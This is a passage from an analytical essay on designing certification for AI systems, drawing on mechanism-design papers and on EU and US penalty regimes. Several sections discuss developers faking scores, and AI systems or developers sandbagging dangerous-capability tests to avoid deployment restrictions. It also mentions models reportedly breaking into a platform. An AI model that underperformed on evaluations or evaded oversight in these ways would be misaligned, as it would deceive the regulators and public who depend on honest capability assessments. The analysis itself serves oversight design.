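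Suppose the certifier publishes only "pass" or "fail", with a pass mark of 50. The public rates systems that pass at 75 and all others at 25. Passing is therefore worth 50 and costs 40, so developers of all systems above 50 apply. The public loses detail about the best fifth of systems but learns something about those between 50 and 80.

A mixture, which Harbaugh and Rasmusen call honours grading, does better still. The certifier gives a plain "pass" to systems that score between 40 and 80 and publishes exact scores above 80. The typical error in the table is the root-mean-square difference between the public's estimate of a system's quality and its true quality.

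| What the certifier publishes | Who applies | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nobody | 29 |
| Exact scores | Developers above 80 | 21 |
| Pass or fail, mark at 50 | Developers above 50 | 14 |
| "Pass" from 40 to 80, exact scores above | Developers above 40 | 10 |

Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that if applying costs anything, the most informative scheme is always either pass/fail or honours grading, never exact scores. But pass/fail can be less informative than exact scores when applying is cheap. If applying costs 20 instead of 40, the typical error is 7 with exact scores, 14 with pass/fail and 4 with the best honours scheme.

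Exact grading can also attract no applicants at all. If good systems are more common than bad ones, the public thinks fairly well of ungraded systems, so developers have less reason to be graded. For example, if the number of systems at each quality level is proportional to that quality, nobody applies for an exact score that costs more than 33, while pass/fail grading can attract applicants at any cost up to 67.

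Issuing several letter grades can be best if the public already expects more of some developers than others. A famous company might not bother to apply for a B, while an unknown one would.

All of this depends on certification being voluntary. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found only five mandatory labels, but all five gave fine or exact grades. An evaluator that depends on developers' goodwill has reason to publish vague grades to attract applicants, but a certifier whose approval is required for deployment doesn't need them for that purpose.

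Such an evaluator must also keep the exact scores from becoming public in other ways. If developers that passed could publish their own scores, those with the best scores would do so, and the unravelling described earlier would begin. The public would soon rate a system with only a "pass" at 50 instead of 75. Its developer would then get 10 after the cost of grading, less than the 25 it could get by skipping the evaluation. Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products for safety, typically keeps exact results confidential.

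### What two false points are worth

Suppose a developer in the example can add two points to its score without improving its system, and the public doesn't notice. The table shows how much it gains, after paying for grading if it applies.

| True quality | Exact scores | Pass or fail, mark at 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 49 | 0 | 10 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 79 | 1 | 0 |
| 90 | 2 | 0 |

Every developer that applies gains a little from false points if the certifier publishes exact scores, whereas under pass/fail most developers gain nothing from them and the few just below the pass mark gain a lot. The developer at 49 gains only 10 because it has to pay 40 to be graded. If grading were compulsory, it would gain the full 50.

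Compulsory grading also makes it easier to compare the total reward for gaming under different disclosure rules. If 100 evenly spread developers could each add two false points to their scores, each would gain 2 under exact scores, or 200 in all (ignoring the ceiling at 100). Under pass/fail, the false points would lift two developers over the cutoff, and each would gain 50, or 100 in all. With four equal grades, they would lift two developers over each of three cutoffs, and each of the six would gain 25, or 150 in all.

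Whether a smaller total means less gaming depends on how much it costs to fake a score. If each false point costs the developer 0.5, every developer games its score when the certifier publishes exact scores, but under pass/fail, developers above the pass mark have no reason to. If each false point costs 2.5, nobody games exact scores, but developers up to 20 points below a pass mark will fake their way over it. Coarse grades reduce gaming when it is cheap and can increase it when it is fairly expensive.

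Honours grading informs the public best in the example, but it brings back some of the temptation to fake points. A developer at 79 that fakes two points moves from a plain "pass", which the public reads as 60, to a published 81, a gain of 21.

A certifier that controls deployment must approve or refuse each system, so it already sets a threshold. Approval may be worth far more to a developer than a better public reputation, in which case hiding scores from the public would do little to reduce the temptation to game the evaluation for developers just below the threshold. Hiding scores removes the reason for developers above the threshold to fake extra points, but it also removes a reason to earn those points honestly.

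### When the certifier wants to make money

In Lizzeri (1999), *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, a certifier with no competitors chooses what to reveal about sellers who know their own quality. In a class of such markets, the certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above a minimal standard, and it can keep a large share of the gains from trade.

The evenly spread developers show why. Suppose grading takes no effort but the certifier charges a fee. If it publishes exact scores, it earns the most by charging 25. Developers above 50 pay, so it earns an average of 12.5 per developer. If it instead passes everyone except the very worst, the public values a developer with a pass at about 50 and one without a pass at close to 0. Nearly every developer will then pay a fee of nearly 50, and the certifier earns about four times as much, even though the public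 learns almost nothing from the certificate.

Lizzeri also shows that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. Without competition, even a certifier that seems selective may have chosen its rule for profit. In Asseyer and Weksler (2024), *Certification Design with Common Values*, the most profitable design leaves some sellers with no information about their own goods. Buyers then can't tell these sellers from those hiding bad results, as in Dye's model of silent managers. A less precise certificate would inform the market better, because more sellers would get certified and show their results.

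The public may also learn about quality from other sources, such as users' experience. Choi and Mukherjee (2020), in *Optimal certification policy, entry, and investment in the presence of public signals*, find that a profit-seeking certifier's report becomes noisier as this outside information improves. A commercial certifier of AI systems would therefore not necessarily publish more because benchmark scores are plentiful.

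### When developers choose the test

In *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019), the seller initially knows no more about the quality of its product than the market does. It privately chooses a test, sees the result and decides whether to disclose it. Sometimes the test produces no verifiable result, so the market again cannot tell whether a silent seller is hiding a result or has none to show.

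DeMarzo and colleagues prove that the seller picks the test under which silence would look worst. Suppose the market expects test A, but silence would look worse under test B. The seller could secretly take B, show a good result and hide a bad one. If the seller hid a bad result, the market would assume the seller had taken A and judge the silence too generously. The seller would therefore gain by switching, so the market can't go on expecting A.

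A seller gains only by standing out from sellers who show no test results. More detail about clearly good products doesn't help a seller do this, so if simple tests are cheaper or more reliable, sellers will use pass/fail tests, and these will be too easy.

Suppose systems are again spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one test in ten yields no verifiable result. Developers choose a pass mark of 24. The public then assigns an estimate of 62 to systems that pass and 24 to those with nothing to show. A system at 30 passes, but 30 is much closer to 24 than to 62, so the public would be better informed if that system failed. The most informative mark lies halfway between the two estimates it produces, which here is 54. Raising the mark from 24 to 54 reduces the public's typical error from 23 points to 18.

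A regulator can achieve this by setting a minimum standard for tests, and developers will then choose the easiest test the standard allows. If taking a test is costly, a slightly higher minimum has a second benefit. Disclosing no result looks less bad, so fewer developers take the test, and the public is still better informed than before.

A certifier that charges for the test also sets a higher pass mark than sellers would choose, but for its own reasons. In one of DeMarzo and colleagues' examples, the pass mark rises from 43.9 to 46.6 on a scale of 100, and the share of sellers who take the test falls from 47% to 30%.

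AI developers usually know something about their systems before they choose a test, unlike the sellers in the main model. In a shorter discussion of this case, DeMarzo and colleagues find that sellers with good news may pick harder tests to set themselves apart, while those with bad news still pick the easy one. An AI developer's choice of evaluator could therefore be informative if the public knows how hard each evaluator's test is.

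### Grades that make developers work harder

So far, quality has been fixed. In Zapechelnyuk (2020), *Optimal Quality Certification*, producers choose it after they learn how the certifier will grade them. As *The comparative statics of persuasion* (2022) describes the set-up, a regulator chooses the rating rule to benefit consumers, who see a product's price and rating but not its quality, and each producer privately knows its own cost of producing quality. Zapechelnyuk finds that simple rules are optimal under standard assumptions. These include pass/fail and quality assurance, which sets a minimum standard and reveals the exact quality of everything above it.

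*Incentivizing Agents through Ratings* (Xiao, 2024) studies a similar problem and shows when each rule is better. Suppose a developer's benefit equals the public's estimate of its quality *q*, and reaching *q* has a cost of *q*²/(2*a*), where *a* is the developer's ability. If the certifier publishes exact scores, the developer raises quality until another point would add as much cost as benefit, which happens at *q* = *a*. Developers with abilities of 20 and 30 therefore reach qualities of 20 and 30, an average of 25.

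If the certifier instead sets a pass mark of 40 and publishes only who passes, both developers reach 40. The weaker one just breaks even, and the stronger one gains about 13. Both do more because neither can get credit for stopping at 20 or 30. The public loses no information, because everyone who passes has done exactly enough to pass. The developers would prefer exact scores, which give them gains of 10 and 15.

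A single mark works less well when abilities differ a lot. Suppose nine developers have an ability of 10 and one has an ability of 40.

- Exact scores lead to an average quality of 13.
- A pass mark of 20 raises it to 20, but the strongest developer does no more than the others.
- Publishing exact scores above a minimum of 20 raises it to 22.
- A low pass at 20 and a high pass at 60 raise it to 24, if developers who would just break even aim for the higher grade.

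Xiao proves that pass/fail certification leads to the highest average quality if there are more developers at each higher level of ability. If developers cluster around a middle level, the certifier should set a minimum score and reveal scores above it. *The comparative statics of persuasion* adds that, in Zapechelnyuk's model, ratings should become more detailed as quality becomes more costly to produce. So if safety work is expensive, pass/fail may tell the public too little.

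These results assume that the regulator wants quality. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, study a strategic certifier instead and find that certification still raises quality, but by less than full information would. The results also assume that effort improves the product, but a pass mark that makes honest developers work harder also gives others more reason to fake, as the developer at 49 shows.

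Evidence from online marketplaces suggests that how high the mark is set also affects who enters a market. According to the American Economic Association, research on eBay's certification of sellers linked stricter requirements to a wider range of quality. Consumers gained mainly in markets with many complaints, where they probably care more about quality. The researcher Xiang Hui notes that a lower mark may be better for services such as ride-sharing, where customers need a decent driver more than an outstanding one. For AI systems that can do serious harm, a wider range of quality would be worrying if the worst systems could still reach users.

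### What a bare "pass" hides

A hospital choosing between two approved systems with scores of 55 and 95 would see the same label on both. People can often understand more detail. Harbaugh and Rasmusen report that the US Federal Trade Commission considered replacing the exact figures on its mandatory energy labels with stars, but found that consumers learned most from exact energy costs.

An insurer would have to charge both developers the same premium. The developer that scored 95 might then go without cover, leaving the insurer with the riskier clients. Researchers could not check whether systems that barely pass cause more accidents than those that pass easily, which is one of the best ways to find out if the test works.

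A rule can require developers to show the certifier everything while the public sees only a grade. In Harbaugh and Rasmusen's model, the certifier measures every applicant exactly and coarsens the result only afterwards.

As Cofone and Strandburg suggest, the certifier could also tell different audiences different things. *Optimal Disclosure of Information to Privately Informed Agents* (Candogan and Strack, 2021) compares tailoring messages to each kind of recipient with sending everyone the same message. With three kinds of recipient, a single message may achieve as little as a third of what the sender could get by tailoring. The paper also cites earlier work showing that one message is enough if the recipient has only two options. By that reasoning, "pass" may be enough for someone deciding whether to use an app, but an insurer choosing among many premiums could need more.

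If certification is voluntary, however, showing insurers the exact scores would undo some of the benefit of a coarse grade. A developer that barely passes applies because others will mistake it for a better one. It has less reason to apply if its insurer can see the score and raise the premium.

Failures raise a similar problem. In Harbaugh and Rasmusen's model, applicants know their own quality, so those who would fail never apply. Real developers can be wrong about their systems, and fear of a published failure could keep them from volunteering for a test. But if a system is already in use inside the company or in another country, the people it affects have a strong interest in knowing that it failed. A certifier could tell the public about a failure only if the system is already in use.

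### What AI evaluators publish

Publication practice in 2025 and 2026 varied widely, from Arena's public scores to the National Security Agency's classified benchmarks.

Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that most outside assessments relied on public information and publicly accessible products. Developers who gave evaluators deeper access usually did so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms were rarely public. They could also strongly influence when such assessments took place, what they covered and whether the findings were published. The public could rarely tell exactly how a test was run, or whether anyone had softened or withheld bad findings.

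This partly resembles what Harbaugh and Rasmusen found for consumer products. Reviewers who can test a camera without its maker's permission tend to publish detailed scores, while voluntary certification schemes publish coarse grades. Similarly, a leaderboard can score any model that is open to the public, but an evaluator needs a company's consent to see its internal records. The resemblance doesn't establish the cause, since companies may also want to protect trade secrets, keep dangerous details from attackers or avoid embarrassment.

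Making access compulsory would help distinguish between these explanations. If evaluators hold back detail mainly to keep developers willing to take part, they would probably publish more once developers could no longer refuse. If the main concern is security, their reports would probably stay about as brief as before.

Evaluators could make even short reports more useful. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to follow a standard structure that covers its scope, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning. They also want each finding to list its assumptions and to expire automatically when those no longer hold, because a change to the model or its surrounding software can make a conclusion misleading within days. A "pass" would then at least include the system version it applies to and the conditions under which it remains valid.

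## Can deployment permissions reward honesty about capability?

A developer usually wants its system to score well, but it may want a low score on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone attack a computer network. Bergemann and colleagues quote 2024 and 2025 policies from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that tie deployment to measured capability. Under these policies, a model that crosses a capability threshold needs stronger safeguards or an approved safety case before general release. That gives a developer or its system a reason to sandbag.

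Treating silence as bad news doesn't help against sandbagging, because the applicant takes the test and shows a real but low result.

Sandbagging also doesn't require a plan. Bergemann and colleagues point out that a system may learn to sandbag through selection, because retraining and removal eliminate only the behaviour that gets noticed. Similarly, a developer that builds many versions and releases whichever one stays under the threshold would select for low scores even if nobody intended it.

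### Caps that never fall

Bergemann and colleagues apply their assumption that capability can be hidden but not faked to the setting of permissions. Suppose an AI system buys supplies for a company. The right amount to spend on a given day, *θ*, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, in millions of dollars. The system sees *θ* and the certifier doesn't. The system has a bias *b*, meaning that it wants to spend *θ* + *b*. If it spends *a*, the payoffs are

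certifier: −(*a* − *θ*)²

system: −(*a* − *θ* − *b*)².

The system's capability *c* is the largest purchase it can manage. The certifier can also impose a cap *k* on spending, so the system spends whichever is smallest of *θ* + *b*, *c* and *k*. (The cap could equally limit its tools or its authority.)

For a system of known bias, the ideal cap is easy to find. The cap matters only on days when the system would like to exceed it, which are the days when *θ* is above *k* − *b*. On those days *θ* is spread evenly between *k* − *b* and 1, and the best fixed amount to spend is the average, (1 + *k* − *b*)/2. This equals *k* when *k* = 1 − *b*. Since the system can't spend more than *c* anyway, the ideal cap is

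min{*c*, 1 − *b*}.

The formula assumes that the bias is no larger than 1/2 or *c*.

The certifier doesn't know *c*, but it knows how bias varies with capability, and it announces in advance which cap follows each score. A system can demonstrate any capability up to its own. Systems have no reason to underperform exactly when the cap never falls as the score rises, because a lower score then brings the same cap or a tighter one. If the cap falls anywhere, a system just above the drop gains by scoring just below it.

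The table applies this to two equally common kinds of system, with the weaker one listed first.

| Capabilities | Biases | Ideal caps | Best caps the certifier can set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.95 | 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.6 and 0.6 |
| 0.6 and 0.95 | 0.4 and 0.1 | 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.6 and 0.9 |
| 0.8 and 0.95 | 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.5 and 0.9 |

In the top row, the certifier would like to cap the stronger system at 0.5, but that system would then score 0.6 and receive the weaker system's cap. Capping both at 0.5 would raise the certifier's average loss on the weaker system from 0.027 to 0.046 and reduce its loss on the stronger one only from 0.088 to 0.083. The certifier does best by capping both at 0.6, which it could have done without evaluating either system. If four systems in five were of the stronger kind, the best common cap would be 0.55, and the weaker systems,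 though fairly harmless, would lose some access because of the stronger ones.

In the middle row, the stronger system has the smaller bias and should get the looser cap, so it would only lose by underperforming on the evaluation. The certifier gives up nothing to get honesty here, but it also gains nothing from the evaluation, because the weaker system can't exceed 0.6 and a common cap of 0.9 would have the same effect on it.

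The evaluation makes a difference in the bottom row, where the weaker system could do more than the certifier wants it to. Without an evaluation, the best common cap is 0.64 and the certifier's average loss is 0.057. An evaluation reduces the loss to 0.046. The weaker system would benefit from the cap of 0.9, but it can't demonstrate the capability required for it.

Bergemann and colleagues prove the general version. When bias rises with capability throughout, evaluating systems never improves on the best common cap, but when bias falls throughout, the certifier does as well as if it knew everything. Evaluation therefore helps set permissions only when bias falls as capability rises over at least some range. For example, with capabilities of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95 and biases of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1, the two weaker systems share a cap of 0.6 and the strongest gets a cap of 0.9.

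### What this means for capability thresholds

Squared error is a mild measure of harm. In this model, even a very biased system gets a cap of at least 0.5 if it is capable enough to use it. A certifier that feared a catastrophe might want to give the most capable systems no permissions. But if the cap fell as capability rose, dangerous systems would pass themselves off as weak ones. The certifier would have to accept that or give every system a cap of zero.

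Under the companies' threshold policies, permissions shrink as measured capability rises, at least until the extra safeguards are in place. These policies can work only if the tests bring out capabilities that the system or its developer would rather hide, or if hiding them has a downside for whoever does it. Bergemann and colleagues note that researchers are developing ways to draw out hidden capabilities that would rule out some kinds of imitation.

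The certifier can get an honest score even if it sometimes fails to detect a hidden capability. Suppose it exposes a hidden capability 70% of the time and then refuses the system. An applicant that hides its capability gets the wide permission meant for weak systems only 30% of the time, so the certifier can make honesty worthwhile by offering strong systems a permission worth 30% as much. This resembles the narrow permit for developers who skip a hard test and has the same drawback, which is that the certifier can't reduce the permission to nothing unless detection is certain.

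The certifier must also stick to its schedule. With a common cap of 0.6 in the top row of the table, the stronger system loses nothing by scoring 0.95, so the certifier can learn its true capability. But the certifier would then prefer to lower that system's cap to 0.5, and a system that expects this will score 0.6 instead. Bergemann and colleagues assume that the designer commits to the schedule but acknowledge that a real designer might revise it after seeing how a system behaves. A regulator under public pressure would find it especially hard to keep to the schedule after learning that a system is dangerous.

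### If the applicant is a developer

The applicant in this model is the AI system itself, but much of the top row of the table could also apply to a company. The argument for caps that never fall requires only that applicants want wider permissions and can hide capability. Both conditions are plausible for a developer that earns more from wider deployment. The formula 1 − *b* doesn't carry over, because it comes from the system's own taste for overspending. A certifier would have to decide separately how much scope to allow at each level of capability.

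The bottom row is more fragile. A system can't perform beyond its ability on the day of the test, but a developer can spend months fitting it to the test beforehand. If the developer of the weaker system faked a score of 0.95, it would get a cap of 0.9 instead of 0.5. A schedule that rises with measured capability therefore removes the reason to sandbag but creates a reason to fit systems to the test, so it is safe only if the test is hard to fit.

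Many developers sell capability, so looking weak can also lose them sales. Suppose wide deployment is worth 100 to a developer, and a low score would cost it 15 in lost sales. The certifier can then reduce the value of a stronger system's permission to 85 before the developer prefers to sandbag. This works only if customers believe the certifier's score. If the score is confidential, or customers can judge the product by trying it, the developer loses no sales by looking weak to the certifier.

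A developer can also miss a capability by not looking hard for it. If finding the capability would lead only to restrictions, the developer has little reason to pay for the search, and its honest report will then understate what the system can do. This is a reason for the certifier to search for capabilities itself.

Enforcement also differs. A designer can often block a system's access to a tool outright, but a certifier that limits how a company deploys its product has to check that the company obeys.

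### Acting on the score less often

So far, hiding capability has not reduced the system's payoff. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) studies a case where it does. The system has capability *η* and chooses a performance level *a*, up to *η*. Its payoff falls by (*η* − *a*)²/2, so it would perform at full capability if nothing else affected its payoff.

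But the score may affect a later decision about deployment. With probability *ω*, the raw score reaches whoever makes that decision, and each point then lowers the chance of deployment by *ν*. The system values deployment at *B* and discounts the future by a factor *δ*. Each point it holds back therefore gains it *δBων* on average. The system holds back until one more point would cost as much as it gains, so its performance is

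*a* = *η* − *δBων*,

or zero if this is negative.

Let capability be 10, *δ* 0.8, *B* 50 and *ν* 0.05. The system scores 8 if the score always reaches the later decision, 9 if it does so half the time, and 10 if it never does. The test is equally accurate in all three cases, and the system performs better on it only because the result is used less often.

This effect is real, but a score that never affects anything is honest and useless for deciding on deployment, and Tian doesn't calculate the best balance between honesty and usefulness. The certifier also doesn't need to use the score at random, since only the product of *ω* and *ν* matters. A certifier that always used the score but gave it half the weight would also get a 9.

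A certifier that knew all these numbers could add the missing two points back. This wouldn't increase the sandbagging, because each extra point would still lower the system's chance of deployment by the same amount. But applicants differ, so a score of 8 could come from a system with a capability of 10 that values deployment at 50, or from one with a capability of 9 that values it at 25.

The result gives some support for keeping certain evaluations separate from approval. A research body could measure capabilities to track the state of the field and promise not to pass individual scores to the certifier. Applicants would have less reason to understate their systems' capabilities, provided they believed the promise. They might doubt that the research body would keep it after finding something alarming.

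### Safeguards that only the developer knows about

A developer may also conceal what it could do about a danger. In *Screening for Choice Sets*, Gan and Li (2026) study agents who privately know which options are feasible. An agent can hide options but can't invent them, and once it reveals an option, the principal can see exactly how that option would affect both sides. Their examples include engineers who propose designs and firms that propose tests to a regulator.

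Suppose releasing a system with standard safeguards is worth 10 to its developer and 2 to the public. Half of all developers know of a stricter safeguard that would reduce their benefit to 6 and raise the public's to 8. A certifier that learned of this safeguard would require it, so these developers don't disclose it, and the public gets 2 from every system.

Gan and Li show that an agent's payoff must never fall as it discloses more, which is the same condition as for caps. The certifier can meet this condition by allowing less deployment to developers who disclose nothing. If it allows them only 60% of full deployment, they get 6, and a developer who knows of the stricter safeguard no longer loses by disclosing it. The public then gets 8 from half of the systems and 1.2 from the rest, an average of 4.6, compared with 5 if the certifier could see every developer's options.

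The restriction burdens developers who really have nothing better to offer, because they lose 40% of their deployment. The certifier must keep the restriction even after it is clear that they have nothing to show, although full deployment would then be better for the public. If fewer than about 12% of developers know of the stricter safeguard, the restriction harms the public more than the disclosures help, and the certifier should allow everyone full deployment.

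In the general solution, the certifier makes its preferred choice wherever that choice would leave an agent better off for disclosing more. Elsewhere, it may have to give agents the same payoff however much they disclose. Gan and Li assume that agents can be ranked so that each has all the options of those below it. They also assume that the certifier can judge any option perfectly once it sees it, which is a strong assumption for a new AI safeguard.

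### A deadline for finding them

Developers may discover the stricter safeguard only after release. In *Screening for Breakthroughs*, Curello and Sinander (2021) ask how to get an agent to disclose such a discovery promptly. One of their examples is a firm that finds a way to cut its greenhouse-gas emissions that would raise its production costs.

Their solution is to set a deadline. An agent that has disclosed nothing gets generous treatment until the deadline, then worse treatment until it discloses. The reward for disclosing is worth exactly as much to the agent as staying silent, so it shrinks as the deadline approaches.

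Suppose the payoffs are the same but now per year, a developer has a 5% chance per year of discovering the stricter safeguard, and everyone discounts at 10% per year. The best deadline is then two and a half years. A developer that has shown nothing gets full deployment until the deadline and 60% deployment afterwards. A developer that discovers the safeguard at the very start and shows it gets the equivalent of 6.9 per year from then on, which the certifier could provide by letting the developer phase the safeguard in. The reward is 6.6 per year if the developer discovers and shows the safeguard after one year, and 6 if it does so at the deadline or later.

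The certifier must balance being too generous to developers who make the discovery early, which happens if the deadline is late, against restricting developers who haven't discovered anything yet, which happens if it is early. In this example, the deadline should come when the chance that the developer has made the discovery reaches 12%, the same figure as before. If discoveries came ten times as fast, the deadline would be three months.

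An abrupt deadline is best here because restricting deployment reduces the developer's benefit and the public's in a fixed ratio. Curello and Sinander find that when this ratio varies, the developer's treatment should usually worsen gradually.

### Paying with future approvals

If a developer will return with more systems, the certifier can use future deployment permissions to reward honesty now. *Dynamic Allocation without Money* (Guo and Hörner, 2020) studies a principal who repeatedly decides whether to supply a good and can reward honesty today only with better treatment later.

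In their two-round example, put in terms of approvals, a developer has one system to release this year and one next year. Each is worth either 3 or 1 to the developer, with equal probability, and only the developer knows which. Each approval harms society by 2.25. A certifier that weighs the developer's benefit against this harm wants to approve only the systems worth 3. If the certifier simply asked, the developer would claim that every system was worth 3.

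The certifier can instead let the developer choose between approval this year and a 50% chance of approval next year. If next year's value doesn't depend on this year's, the later system is worth 2 on average, so the 50% chance is worth 1. A developer whose system is worth 1 this year is therefore indifferent between the two. The average net benefit is 0.31, compared with 0.75 if the certifier could see the values and 0.25 if the developer gets one approval to use in either year.

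The scheme works less well if a system's value tends to stay the same from year to year. Suppose it stays the same 80% of the time. A developer whose system is worth 1 this year then expects it to be worth only 1.4 next year, so the certifier has to offer a 71% chance of approval next year, and the net benefit drops to 0.07. If the value stays the same more than six times in seven, the certifier does best to approve nothing. Guo and Hörner also find that in their longer model, future allocations can't be used to learn the agent's value if that value never changes.

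Promises of future approvals might therefore help a certifier learn which of its systems a developer cares about most, since that varies from one release to the next, but they would reveal little about whether the developer is careless, because carelessness tends to last. As with waiting, a developer's eagerness is evidence of safety only if safer systems are worth more to it.

Over many rounds, the best scheme gives the developer a number of approvals that it may claim in a row without questions. Claiming one uses it up, and passing up a turn adds more at the end of the run. Eventually the number either reaches zero, and the developer never gets another approval, or becomes unlimited, and the developer gets every approval it asks for. With the values above and no persistence, the chance that it reaches zero is five in six. Neither outcome would be tolerable in AI certification. Guo and Hörner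 acknowledge that when the number reaches zero, both sides would be better off starting again. But a developer that expects a fresh start has less reason to use its approvals sparingly.

Payments reverse this pattern. In another of Tian's examples, the designer and the system can pay each other, and the designer at first grants less control than it would if it knew the system's type. The part of this gap caused by the system's initial private information shrinks at a constant rate, which is a reason to start with narrow permissions and widen them in stages. Guo and Hörner find that without payments, decisions are efficient at first and get worse. A certifier may still want to start with a narrow trial to learn about a system, but the argument from models with payments doesn't apply when there are none.

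Bird and Frug (2016), in *Dynamic Nonmonetary Incentives*, describe a closer regulatory parallel, in which an antitrust authority that can't pay a firm might persuade it to carry out a merger that benefits the public by promising to allow profitable mergers later. They find that the authority should reward the firm with a period of leniency that starts immediately, rather than a fixed number of approvals, because this fulfils the promise sooner and lets the authority make new ones.

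The authority can run out of things to promise. If opportunities for leniency arrive at rate *λ*, each is worth *g* to the firm, and the firm discounts at rate *r*, then permanent leniency is worth

*λg*/*r*.

No reward can exceed this. Once the authority has promised permanent leniency, it can't persuade the firm to do anything more.

### What a race does to these promises

Suppose that telling the certifier about a dangerous capability would cost a developer 25 in lost business. In return, the certifier offers to approve some minor releases that it would otherwise refuse. On average, one such release comes up each month, and its approval is worth 1 to the developer. At a discount rate of 1% per month, approving these releases indefinitely is worth 100, and approving them for 29 months is enough to cover the loss of 25.

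Now suppose the developer is in a race, and each month there is a 9% chance that a rival makes its products worthless. This raises its effective discount rate to about 10% per month. Permanent leniency is then worth only 10, so no promise about the future can make up for the 25. The same arithmetic applies if the developer doubts that the certifier will still exist, or have the same rules, in two years.

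Impatience weakens one motive for sandbagging. In Tian's formula, a system that cares less about later deployment holds back fewer points to protect it. But this helps only when the score affects a later decision. If a high score delays the release the developer is racing to make, the race makes sandbagging more tempting.

A certifier in this position would have to reward honesty with something immediate. It could offer faster evaluation, because a month's lead is worth more in a race. A developer that revealed a dangerous capability could be evaluated first, which would make up for some of the deployment scope it lost. But this would rush the evaluation of the systems that most need a slow one.

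## Are payments and penalties really unavailable in AI regulation?

So far we have mostly assumed that the certifier cannot charge or fine a developer, but real governments can do both. The European Union can fine the largest AI developers hundreds of millions of euros, and two US states have adopted much smaller penalties. The assumption that utility is non-transferable is therefore literally false, but it can still be close to the truth if payments are small compared with the gains from deployment, if they come late, or if developers can expect never to pay them.

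### When a fine deters

A fine can deter developers of unsafe systems without deterring developers of safe ones, even when a fee can't, because the fine depends on evidence about the system. Suppose a safe system and an unsafe one are each worth 100 to their developers. Any fee that keeps one developer from applying also keeps out the other. Now suppose the certifier charges no fee but imposes a fine of 200 if it later concludes that a system is unsafe. It reaches that conclusion for 60% of unsafe systems and, by mistake, for 5% of safe ones. The expected fine is 120 for the unsafe system and 10 for the safe one, so only the developer with the safe system applies.

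The same arithmetic applies to gaming. Let *G* be what a developer gains on average by gaming an evaluation, *F* the fine and *p* the chance of detection. The fine deters if

*pF* > *G*.

If gaming brings in 100 million and the fine is 300 million, the chance of detection must exceed one third to deter it. If the developer pays the fine two years later and discounts at 10% per year, the chance must exceed about 40%. If courts also overturn half of all such fines, the chance must exceed about 81%.

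A fine too small to deter gaming can still help, because it lets the certifier offer a narrower permit to developers who skip the hard test. The threat of withdrawing approval has the same effect.

### What the law allows in December 2026

The table shows the highest fine for a developer with annual revenue of 10 billion, in euros or dollars.

| Law | Status | Highest fine | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
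| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2026 | €300 million | 3% |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation | 0.01% |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | 0.01% or 0.03% |

The European Commission's *Article 101* caps EU fines at 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million cap applies to any developer with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in principle be fined 30% of it.

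For a large developer, a fine of 3% of turnover is about eleven days' revenue. If gaming lets the developer in the table release a model six weeks early, and the model makes a profit of €50 million a week, the gain is €300 million. The fine would only cancel that gain even if detection were certain. At €10 million a week, the gain is €60 million, and a 20% chance of detection is enough to cancel it.

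The state penalties are far too small for this purpose. California's applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a single violation can cost at most 0.2% of revenue. The developer in the table would lose 1% of its annual revenue only after a hundred proven violations.

All three laws penalise false or missing disclosure. In the EU, a developer that gives the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information faces the same maximum fine as one that breaks the underlying rules. A developer that refuses the Commission access to its model for an evaluation also faces that maximum, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The maximum is lower for misleading a national authority or a notified body (the EU's term for an approved certifier of high-risk products). Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*, a law firm's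 copy of the relevant articles, gives it as 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, whichever is higher for a large company.

Equal ceilings can make lying attractive to a developer that has already broken a rule. Suppose it would pay €300 million if it admitted the violation. If it lies and the Commission imposes one fine for both offences, it pays €300 million only if the Commission finds out, so lying is cheaper on average. If the Commission imposes two full fines, admitting the violation is cheaper once the chance of detection exceeds one half. Halving the fine for developers who confess would lower that threshold to one quarter.

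The chance of detection depends on the Commission's staff and on what others tell it. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives the size of the evaluation unit. The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The same article reports that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, objected that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post.

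Fines for false statements also don't cover all gaming. A developer that fits its system to a test and then reports the score accurately may not have said anything false. Selective disclosure is easier to punish, at least in the EU, because the law there covers incomplete answers, but only if the Commission asked for the information the developer left out.

The Commission can restrict a model's access to the EU market as well as impose fines, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For most developers, such a restriction would be a bigger loss than eleven days' revenue.

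### A licence that pays only compliant providers

A regulator can also build the payment into the approval, as the licensing scheme from Singh and colleagues does. A provider pays an entry fee *C*, chooses a licence from a menu, and may charge at most π(*z*) when the evidence about its model is *z*. This limit lies between zero and a cap *R*, which is larger than *C*.

A model's evidence distribution is how often it produces each possible result. The menu works perfectly if no non-compliant provider can expect to earn more than *C* under any licence, and every compliant provider can expect to earn more than *C* under at least one.

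The simplest licence pays *R* if the model passes a test and nothing if it fails. A provider expects to recover its fee, *C*, only if its chance of passing exceeds *C*/*R*. In the experiment with pictures of birds, the fee was 15 and the payment was capped at 250, so the test would have to pass no more than 6% of non-compliant models to deter their providers from applying.

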